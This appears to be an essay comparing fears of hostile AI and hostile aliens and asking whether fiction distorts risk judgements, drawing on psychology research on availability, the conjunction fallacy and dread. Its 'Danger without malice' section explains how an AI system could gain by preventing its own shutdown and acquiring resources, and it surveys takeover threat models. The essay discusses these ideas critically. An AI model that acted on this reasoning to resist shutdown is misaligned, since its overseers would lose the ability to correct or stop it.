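# Fear of hostile AI and hostile aliens, and how it affects judgements of risk

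## What is being compared and what distortion would mean

Hostile artificial intelligence and hostile extraterrestrials are two of the most familiar ways that humanity ends in novels and films. Computer scientists and philosophers have also written seriously about machines that escape human control, as have astronomers and a few risk analysts about what contact with another civilization might do to ours. Critics hold that people's fears come mostly from the fiction, and that the public and governments misjudge the danger as a result. Testing that claim requires knowing what each threat amounts to outside fiction, and what it could mean to be wrong about an event that has never happened.

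### The two threats

The AI threat concerns a future system that far exceeds people at planning, research and persuasion, and that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Such a system need not be malicious, so "hostile AI" is a loose but convenient name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Misaligned machines could also kill people simply by outcompeting them for land and energy. Omaar includes this version in her summary of the idea in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*, though she rejects the whole idea.

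The range of possible outcomes is wider for aliens, since nobody knows anything about them. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) worked through what might follow contact. A selfish civilization might want Earth's resources, human labour or even human entertainers. An unselfish one might still destroy humanity to protect others from a species that expands fast and ruins its surroundings. Another might destroy humanity by accident. Baum and his colleagues argue that humans would almost certainly lose any fight, because people have had radio for only about a century and any civilization able to make contact has probably had advanced technology for much longer.

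The astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle opposed sending signals to other stars for fear of attack, and the geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers naïve for wanting to send them. Livio (2015) recalled in *Intelligent Machines* that the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of advanced aliens in 2010 and of full artificial intelligence in 2014.

In both dangers, a more capable mind gets what it wants and humanity is in the way. But companies are building AI systems now, whereas a hostile civilization would have to exist, notice Earth and be able to act against it. In his list of threats, Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways for humanity to end, in rough order of probability and ahead of asteroids. He put aliens among the slow endings of a far future, thought an encounter any time soon very unlikely, and was content to leave the problem to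 later generations because nobody can do anything about it today.

### Who has warned about AI

The best-known warning about AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award and are the two most cited computer scientists, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and a former president of Estonia. It notes that no leader of Meta had signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,'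 Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories from the AI field.

The sentence ranks the danger of extinction but gives no probability, date or account of how it would happen, so someone who thought the chance was one in a hundred could sign it alongside someone who thought it was one in two. This was partly deliberate, since the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared the worry. The signatures are good evidence that the fear is not confined to films, but poor evidence of how large the danger is. Hinton and Bengio have since gone further, both signing a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

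Commentators had linked the two fears well before 2023. A writer for Quartz (2018) argued that AI had replaced aliens as the great popular fear. He began with a report that two US Navy pilots had met an inexplicable flying object in 2004 and that the Pentagon had run a secret programme to study such cases. He thought that the news would once have caused a frenzy, but that in 2018 it had trouble competing with scandals and tax bills, and that people who worried about the fate of the species now worried about computers. His evidence consists of films and headlines, with no measurement of what anybody feared. The films also don't show one fear neatly replacing the other, because *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, two of his main examples of AI anxiety, date from 1982 and 1984, within the decades when he says the public was obsessed with aliens.

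Some of those who warn about AI use the same alien imagery. Hinton told an interviewer for The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) that AI was "like aliens have landed on our planet", and that people hadn't noticed because the aliens speak such good English. He called a later talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology *Living with Alien Beings*. So we cannot simply divide the people involved into sober experts and storytellers.

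### What a story can change

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guidelines for organisations, defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and evaluating a risk, with the choice of a response coming afterwards. For dangers on this scale, it is more useful to widen the term slightly to mean judging how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what could be done about it. This sense includes what could be done because, as Bostrom points out, a risk deserves more attention, other things equal, when human action can make it much more or less probable.

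An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The harm must be permanent, so on Bostrom's account a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. Hostile AI and hostile aliens both qualify, at least in their worst versions. Both are also speculative threats, meaning possible harms that have not yet happened and whose probability we cannot estimate from past frequencies. Speculative threats are not necessarily imaginary; for example, a first nuclear war was a speculative threat in 1950.

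A story can change how likely and how severe people judge a threat to be, how they picture the harm coming about, and how they rank the threat against other concerns.

| What shifts | AI example | Alien example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A viewer of *The Terminator* thinks a machine uprising likelier, having learned nothing about real systems. | A film-goer raises the odds of invasion without asking whether any civilization lies within reach. |
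| Severity | A film in which a few heroes switch the robots off makes an AI catastrophe look survivable. | A last-minute human victory hides how one-sided a war with an older civilization would be. |
| Mechanism | People watch for armed robots and overlook software that carries out a badly specified goal. | People picture saucers over cities and overlook harm that the visitors never intended. |
| Rank | A ministry prepares for rogue machines and neglects biased software in its own offices. | A parliament debates a ban on messages to the stars while asteroid surveys go short of money. |

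Someone can judge one of the four correctly and another wrongly. For example, they may have the probability of an AI disaster about right but guard against the wrong thing because they took the mechanism from a film. Survey answers can also mix these judgements together. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines affect opinion. They first asked people what AI was capable of causing, then realised that the answers might be mixing up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In later studies they asked about likelihood and impact separately.

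Rank is the hardest of the four to call mistaken, because it depends on values as well as facts. Bostrom thought that even a one per cent chance of existential disaster would deserve very serious attention, given the stakes. A reader could accept that probability but reject his conclusion without making a factual error.

### Distorted compared with what?

Distortion is a shift in judged likelihood, severity, mechanism or priority that the evidence does not justify. To show it, a critic needs some idea of what the evidence does justify. This is easy enough for car crashes, because we have counts of them. It is harder for asteroids, but geology and astronomy supply a record, and the disagreements between estimates are tolerable. Bostrom estimates that an object a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, while a 2022 paper gives once in 100,000.

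That paper, *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022), is an attempt to produce the missing number for aliens. There are no alien invasions to count, so Caballero counts human ones. He finds 51 countries that invaded another between 1915 and 2022, multiplies each country's share of all the invasions by its share of world military spending, adds up the results and divides by the 195 countries in the world. This gives 0.026 per cent (0.028 at the upper limit), which he treats as the chance that humanity today would invade an inhabited planet. Over the past half-century, invasions have become rarer while energy use has grown. He extends both trends for about 260 years, to when humanity might be able to travel between nearby stars, and the chance falls to 0.0014 per cent.

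He then assumes that the galaxy holds up to 15,785 civilizations, which makes 0.22 of a malicious one, and at least 40 billion habitable planets. The probability that a message sent to one such planet reaches a malicious civilization should therefore be

0.22 ÷ 40,000,000,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹²,

or 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent. Caballero prints 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent, a hundred times more. He seems to have multiplied two percentages as though they were plain numbers. He also compares his result, which is a probability per message, with the yearly probability of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

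The arithmetic can be corrected, but the deeper problem is that nothing connects the inputs to aliens. About two-thirds of the starting figure comes from the United States alone, with its 14 invasions and 38 per cent of military spending, and there is no reason to think that American foreign policy is representative of how civilizations around other stars behave. The number of civilizations is just as uncertain. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, noted that nobody knows how many conditions a planet must meet before intelligence appears on it. If the conditions are roughly equally hard to meet, the probability *P* of meeting them all shrinks exponentially with their number. Lacki spread his prior (the belief one holds before looking at the evidence) evenly over ln(1 − ln *P*), which in effect gives the range from ten conditions to a hundred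 about as much weight as the range from a hundred to a thousand. He ended with 18 per cent confidence that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe, whereas Caballero's upper limit is thousands of civilizations in this galaxy. The estimates differ because they start from different assumptions, not because either author made a blunder on this point.

The AI case has no past frequency either. Engineers can study the failures of existing systems, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the Quartz writer says praised Hitler within an hour of its launch in 2016. Such cases help show whether machines do things their makers did not intend, but not how often very advanced machines would kill everybody. Humanity's survival so far is no comfort, because these are threats "we have no track record of surviving", as Bostrom put it in the later essay *Existential Risk*. He thinks survival is weak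 evidence of safety even for older dangers, because observers remain only on planets that escaped destruction and would therefore find a record of survival however common destruction was.

Critics cannot judge whether a fear is distorted by waiting to see whether it comes true. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time because people have to base decisions on what they know when they make them. By the same reasoning, the absence of a disaster involving AI or aliens would not by itself show that fear was distorted or that indifference was sound.

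We can test for distortion without knowing the true probability, because some judgements are wrong whatever it is. Anyone who rates extinction by robot armies as more likely than extinction by AI of any kind has made a logical mistake, since the second includes the first. And if a film that contains no information about the risk moves a person's estimate from two per cent to ten, at least one of the two estimates was unjustified, though nobody can tell which.

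### Error in both directions

Bostrom suggested that fiction can distort estimates of risk in both directions, and he called this good-story bias. People get many of their ideas about the future from fiction, which favours disasters with heroes in them. A sudden extinction that leaves nobody to fight back makes a poor film. Audiences may therefore overrate robot wars and alien invasions and dismiss duller catastrophes as far-fetched. Correcting for this would lower some estimates and raise others, and Bostrom thought it might well raise the total estimated risk. Critics of AI alarm can easily miss this, because they usually assume that stories push estimates up from a sensible starting point.

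A story can also make the danger it portrays seem less credible. Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek raised this concern in a 2014 article for The Independent, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". They offered no data on whether films have this effect, which is an empirical question. If films frighten some viewers and reassure others, the average opinion could stay the same even though many viewers changed their minds.

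No single kind of evidence can settle all this. Psychological theory gives reasons to expect an error, and often its direction, but does not establish that anyone has made it here. Bostrom called the study of risk perception "active but rather messy" and warned against applying findings about personal risks to existential ones. The history of earlier alarms shows how people and governments behaved when they believed a threat, but the record is biased because no historian would survive to record a correct alarm about extinction. Counting themes in films and news reports shows what audiences were exposed to, but not what they took from it. Polls come closer to measuring belief, but a poll alone cannot show whether a fear came from a film or from reading the researchers' work.

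Experiments can identify what causes a change in risk estimates, within limits. Hoes and Gilardi showed some of their 10,800 participants headlines about AI catastrophe, showed others different headlines or none, and compared the groups' answers. They measured the effect of five headlines on answers given in the same survey. A lifetime of watching films may have a different effect, and a participant whose estimate rises may have been misled or may have learned something.

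Specialists' estimates are the nearest thing to a benchmark in either field, though an imperfect one, because specialists grew up with the same films as everyone else. Baum and colleagues complained that many published discussions of alien contact assume whichever scenario suits the author's hopes and fears. They described more harmful outcomes than any other kind themselves, but cautioned that the number of outcomes on a list doesn't indicate how likely they are.

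## Psychological explanations of why hostile minds frighten people

For half a century psychologists have studied how people judge the chances of floods, divorces, illnesses and nuclear accidents. Hardly any of the classic experiments involved aliens or intelligent machines, so applying their results to either is an extrapolation. But people in these experiments made errors on questions with checkable answers, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when the answer can't be checked.

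### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K in third place. In another study, people listened to a list that mixed 19 famous names of one sex with 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 people then asked whether the list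 had more men's or women's names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Anyone can check these answers by counting. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people judge the probability of one-off events in a similar way, by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems probable if a compelling story comes to mind and impossible if none does. They suggested that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one. This example is the closest the original paper comes to discussing killer machines, and it relies on readers' experience, with no supporting data.

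The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, applies the heuristic to AI, arguing that experts and laypeople alike draw on fiction because history contains few examples of the world nearly ending, and fewer still caused by a new technology. One of his examples is Ian Hogarth, co-author of a yearly report on AI, who referred to *Jurassic Park* while warning about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times. Such references are good evidence that people use films to explain the worry, but weaker evidence that films produced it, because someone who became worried by reading technical papers might still mention *The Terminator*, knowing that the audience has seen it.

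### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People who rate the specific event as more likely than the broader one commit the conjunction fallacy.

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent of the students chose the second, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They proposed that people judged how closely each description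 resembled Linda.

A later part of the same work concerns disasters. In 1982 some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together. Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent, and another put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47 per cent. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to believe.

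Some psychologists think part of the error comes from language. "Probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary English, and people who face an oddly trivial question may look for a reading that makes sense of it. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by asking people which statement about Linda they would bet on to win ten dollars, and 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. The fallacy is real, but how often people commit it depends a good deal on the question. It becomes much rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities, and only 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed it when they rated the two statements on a scale.

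In *The Terminator*, a military computer becomes self-aware, decides to exterminate people, starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. Each added step makes the story more gripping but less probable, because all of the steps have to happen. The same is true of the detailed scenarios that AI researchers write to explain how a real system might escape control, so a reader who finds one of them convincing should judge it less likely than it seems.

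Reasoning from scenarios can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that it makes outcomes that need a chain of likely steps seem likelier than equally probable outcomes that could happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways. Their example of the second kind is the failure of a careful plan. If humanity could lose control of advanced AI by many different routes, people might overrate the one they have seen in a film and underrate the total risk.

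### Films as if they were history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, gave the best-known account of how fiction misleads people. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reported that when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

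According to Yudkowsky, people treat *The Terminator* as a historical case, as though its events had happened on another planet much like Earth, and then ask whether history will repeat itself. He does not think that viewers believe such films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *The Terminator*'s story. He caught himself treating fiction as history when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He indignantly replied that the character had been crippled, before realising that there was no such person.

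A novelist also has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give several possibilities with a probability for each. Yudkowsky parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

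His main complaint is about which possibilities people consider. He calls the future of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a 100-bit proposition is one among 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. After 98 bits only about four candidates remain, and choosing between them is the easier part. Somebody who starts by asking whether machines will put us in capsules has skipped the first 98 bits, because a screenwriter chose that possibility for reasons unrelated to evidence. The number 100 is only an illustration, but the same reasoning shows why refuting the film is also a poor use of time. The discussion turns to who would win a war with robots and never gets to how many kinds of machine mind might be possible, or what each would do.

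Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom on the bias towards thinking disasters are more likely when they make a good story, but thinks correcting for it is not enough. A reader who adjusted by judging robot wars less likely and sudden extinction more likely would still be reasoning from stories.

Neither writer measured anything, and Yudkowsky's evidence is his own conversations. People who mention *The Terminator* when they first hear of a topic may set the film aside a minute later. He also undervalues fiction as a source of questions. A story can introduce someone to the idea that a machine might follow an instruction too literally, which is fine as long as they then look for evidence elsewhere.

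### Dread, unfamiliarity and neglected odds

Availability explains why a danger seems likely, but not why people tolerate one danger and demand protection from another that kills fewer people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this by asking people to rate 30 hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how voluntary, controllable and familiar each one was. Slovic set out his findings in *Perception of risk* (1987).

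The ratings fell into two broad groups. The first, which Slovic called dread, combines a feeling of having no control with the potential for catastrophe and death. The second, how unknown the hazard is, covers whether it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Dread was closely related to how risky laypeople thought a hazard was. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people saw them as familiar and voluntary and worried about them far less.

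A superintelligent machine or an alien fleet would presumably score near the extreme too, since each would be new, catastrophic, poorly understood and beyond anyone's control. Fearing them for these reasons is not a mistake, because a hazard that could kill everybody at once, and that nobody could stop once it began, is worse in those respects than one that kills a few people each year. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) makes the same point about technology in general. Multiplying probability by harm leaves out things that people reasonably care about, including whether they consented to the risk and whether they can influence it. It would be a mistake, however, to treat dread as evidence of how likely a hazard is.

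The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion often makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely stop responding to how likely it is. Some of his main evidence comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which people said how much they would pay to avoid different chances of losing 20 dollars or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock.

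| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The median price people would pay to avoid losing money rises steeply with the probability of the loss. When the probability of an electric shock rises 99-fold, the median price to avoid it rises by less than half. Sunstein feared that public demand would lead governments to pass expensive laws against vivid but very unlikely disasters.

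If he is right, somebody with a clear picture of human extinction might react similarly to a one-in-a-hundred chance of it and a one-in-a-million chance. This would be a serious error, because the two probabilities should lead to very different policies. But spending heavily to avoid a small chance of extinction isn't in itself a sign of probability neglect, since the harm would be enormous. To detect the error, we would have to change the probability and see whether the person's reaction changed.

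### How alarm spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein, describes how these individual errors might spread from person to person. A few people express alarm about a danger, and the reports make it easier to bring to mind. Others, who know little about it, take the alarm as evidence that there is something to worry about. Still others have doubts but keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Each person who expresses alarm makes the danger more familiar and makes others more likely to do the same. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed this process "availability entrepreneurs". Their leading example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump, where they thought that public fear was much greater than the evidence of harm justified.

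Silence can spread in the same way. If researchers fear that talking about human extinction will make them look foolish, they say nothing, and their colleagues conclude that nobody is worried. The Center for AI Safety hoped its statement would break this kind of silence. A critic could describe the same statement as an attempt to start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein's theory does not show which view is right, because justified warnings also spread by repetition.

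Kasperson and colleagues borrowed a broader model from communications engineering. Information about a risk passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaigners and friends. Each one drops part of the message, strengthens other parts and sends it on. They identify four features of the information that can increase alarm: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. They add that a message with little factual content can spread widely, at least for a time, if it comes from a prestigious source. Most of these factors apply to AI warnings, which have famous signatories, prompt public disputes between experts and are easy to illustrate with pictures of robots.

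People then act on the message, and their actions have further consequences. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and turned much of the public against nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor. A train wreck that kills many people may have no such effects, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system worries them more because they take it as a sign of worse to come.

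The model also covers dangers that society plays down. The paper lists indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented hazards that the public largely ignored at the time. It presents the model as a first framework and leaves open whether it will ever predict which risks get amplified. Until it does, people can fit it to almost any reaction after the fact.

Kasperson and colleagues also challenge the idea of distortion itself. They claim there is "no such thing as" a true risk separate from a socially distorted one, because how society responds is part of the risk. This is persuasive for Three Mile Island, where most of the damage came from the response, but much less so for the chance that something kills everyone. Public reactions might change that chance, but it does not depend on what risk means to different cultures. Kasperson and colleagues also still partly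 rely on the distinction when they warn that playing down a hazard can lead to "underestimation and underresponse".

### Were people born to suspect aliens and machines?

In *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017), a psychologist proposes one explanation for the fear of both aliens and AI. Before there were courts and police, strangers were dangerous, so people had good reason to be nervous when they found an abandoned camp or an unfamiliar tool. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who became wary at the slightest sign of an unknown mind, and warier still if the signs pointed to a capable one. For example, the tracks of twenty strangers are more frightening than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is more frightening than a fishing pole. On this account, people now apply the same suspicion to any unknown agent, and powerful AI triggers it because it resembles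 a very capable stranger.

The psychologist gives two examples to show that the suspicion extends beyond humans. People imagine that aliens would cross interstellar space to conquer, enslave or molest them, which is what they fear from other groups of humans. And in almost every ghost story, death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless killer, though there is no obvious reason why it should. The essay then argues that the suspicion is wrong because intelligence does not make a creature aggressive. Pandas, sloths and baleen whales are far cleverer than wasps and centipedes, but less aggressive. Dogs became tamer as people bred them, while also learning to guide the blind and sniff out bombs. The essay argues that people will design AI as they bred dogs, and so will choose its temperament.

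The first half of this is plausible, but aliens and ghosts are weak evidence for it. Both come mostly from stories, which need a threat. Good-story bias would produce the same murderous ghosts and invading aliens even in a species with no inherited fear of strangers. The essay also omits friendly cases, such as *E.T.*, guardian angels and the ancestral spirits whom people in many societies ask for protection.

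The animals show that intelligence and aggression can exist without each other, which few people who worry about AI would deny. But a clever creature can be dangerous without being hostile, as baleen whales are to the krill they eat by the tonne.

An experiment could test the evolutionary explanation more directly. Researchers could describe the same dangerous system, with the same probability of harm, to two groups. They would present it to one group as a mind with its own aims and to the other as a machine with none. If people evolved to be wary of unknown agents, the first group should be more afraid. The researchers could then vary how capable and unfamiliar the agent was, since the theory predicts that fear rises with both. To separate inherited from learned suspicion, they would need to include people who have seen few films about robots and aliens, preferably from several cultures.

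Even a clear result would leave open whether the fear is justified. People may well have evolved to fear snakes, but some snakes are venomous. According to a discussion on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, advanced machines might set off instincts meant for predators and hostile tribes, but those instincts could be right if the machines ended up behaving like predators. A contributor to Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists and writers, draws the opposite lesson from the same evolutionary story. The contributor argues that the threats our ancestors could do something about were mostly close to their own size and "actively wanted to hurt us", so people became good at spotting nastiness but remained bad at spotting dangers that involve none.

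### Danger without malice

The main technical argument that AI could be dangerous does not involve malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it can plan ahead and understands its situation, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its game. Omohundro argues that systems with very different goals would share these tendencies unless their designers took specific steps to counteract them.

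The reasoning applies to almost any goal. Suppose a system estimates that it has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if someone shuts it down. Staying on then raises its estimated chance of success by 80 percentage points, whether the task is curing a disease or counting paper clips. If it finds a way to prevent the shutdown that lowers its chance of success by less than that, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, the plan that includes prevention scores higher.

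Bostrom divided the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we cannot expect a machine to be kind just because it is very clever. The Quillette psychologist uses the pandas to make half of this point, concluding that we needn't expect it to be cruel. The second claim is that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. In principle this applies to aliens too. A civilization could find matter and energy useful without sharing the human obsession with conquest, but both are plentiful in space, so it might have little reason to come to Earth for them.

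Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers *Fantasia* to *The Terminator* as an illustration of dangerous AI, according to Sinai and Synapses' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*. In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, and the broom, which bears him no ill will, keeps fetching it until the place floods.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Émile Torres (2017) replied to an article by Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, on why AI is not an existential threat. Torres said Shermer's argument had little to do with the problems that safety researchers study. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* (2018), a reply to an earlier essay in the magazine, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which engineers build a perfectly ethical superintelligence.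 It studies the lives of sentient creatures, concludes that suffering nearly always outweighs happiness and that nobody can suffer from not existing, and decides out of kindness that there should be no more of us. This conclusion rests on a bleak and disputed view of suffering, but in this scenario even benevolence would not guarantee safety. The essay also suggests that the first such machine is more likely to come from a military arms race than from compassionate researchers, and that wariness would be just as sensible if intelligent aliens arrived.

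The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since despots are the product of natural selection in one species of primate and machines have no such history. *Lemoine Syndrome*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, goes further and denies that AI wants anything at all. It attributes the fear that AI would resist being unplugged to a projection of human feelings. Both criticisms apply to films like *The Terminator*, but they don't answer Omohundro's argument, which relies on neither evolution nor feelings. A chess program, for example, protects its king effectively without wanting anything in the human sense.

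The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people project their fear of hostile AI from modern companies, because a machine that pursues one goal and ignores everything else that people value sounds a lot like a company pursuing profit. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander accepts the likeness but attributes it to both being optimization processes, which push relentlessly towards one measure. Evolution does the same with reproduction, and politics with electability. If he is right, the likeness is no reason to think the danger imaginary, because companies are an example of it.

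Others doubt that developers will lose control of AI's goals. Another contributor to Edge calls the fear of an AI takeover irrational because nearly all AI works in narrow domains towards clear goals that people have specified, such as balancing an electrical grid or recommending products. This argument applies much less well to general-purpose assistants that carry out long tasks on their own. The Quillette psychologist's claim that AI will have "whatever emotions we wish to give it" also assumes that engineers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

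A better objection is that the argument describes what would be useful to an idealized system, one that pursues a goal consistently, plans far ahead and has no rule against resisting its operators. Engineers might build systems that lack one of these features, or train them to accept being shut down, and Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract the tendencies. So the argument establishes that a system can be dangerous without malice, and it gives a reason to check real systems for these tendencies, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

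### Why people may also fear too little

Many of the same habits of mind can make people dismiss a real danger. Availability has this effect when people have no examples to remember. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and called them "prisoners of their experience". The largest flood they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Nobody has lived through an extinction or an invasion from space, so by this reasoning people would worry about neither unless films gave them examples to remember.

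People also reject ideas because they sound absurd. This habit usually saves time, since most claims that sound absurd are false and nobody can examine every design for a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky calls it absurdity bias when people reject a claim because it is strange instead of looking at the evidence. Fiction may make this bias worse, as Hawking and his co-authors feared when *Transcendence* was in cinemas.

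A third habit is to assume that things will go on much as before. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that important technologies often still seem decades away about five years before they arrive, even to scientists close to the work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because the technology came sooner than expected. When the essay appeared on the discussion site MetaFilter, one reader replied that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than they had been alive. To know which error is more common, we would need a list of predictions chosen by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

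Finally, people respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, so multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the average by about a tenth. People probably pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil and chose an amount based on how the picture made them feel.

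If people are insensitive to the number of human deaths, they will not find the extinction of eight billion people anything like eight thousand times as bad as the death of one million. Probability neglect would make them overreact to an unlikely catastrophe, while insensitivity to numbers would make them underrate how bad it would be. The same person can make both errors. They may be badly frightened by a film about killer robots and still see no reason to give the danger more attention than an ordinary accident.

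## Alien alarms since 1938 and what followed

The psychologists' experiments mostly asked people about dangers they weren't facing. But a few times since 1938, people have had some reason to think that aliens had arrived or soon might, and there are records of what they and their governments did. Not all the records are reliable, and the most famous is one of the least reliable.

### The Martians in New Jersey

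On the evening of 30 October 1938, the American radio network CBS broadcast a play about Martians landing at Grover's Mill, New Jersey. Orson Welles and his theatre company had adapted it from H. G. Wells's 1898 novel *The War of the Worlds* and told much of the story through fake news bulletins. The next day, the New York Times described a "wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners (article reprinted in The Old Radio Times, 2013).

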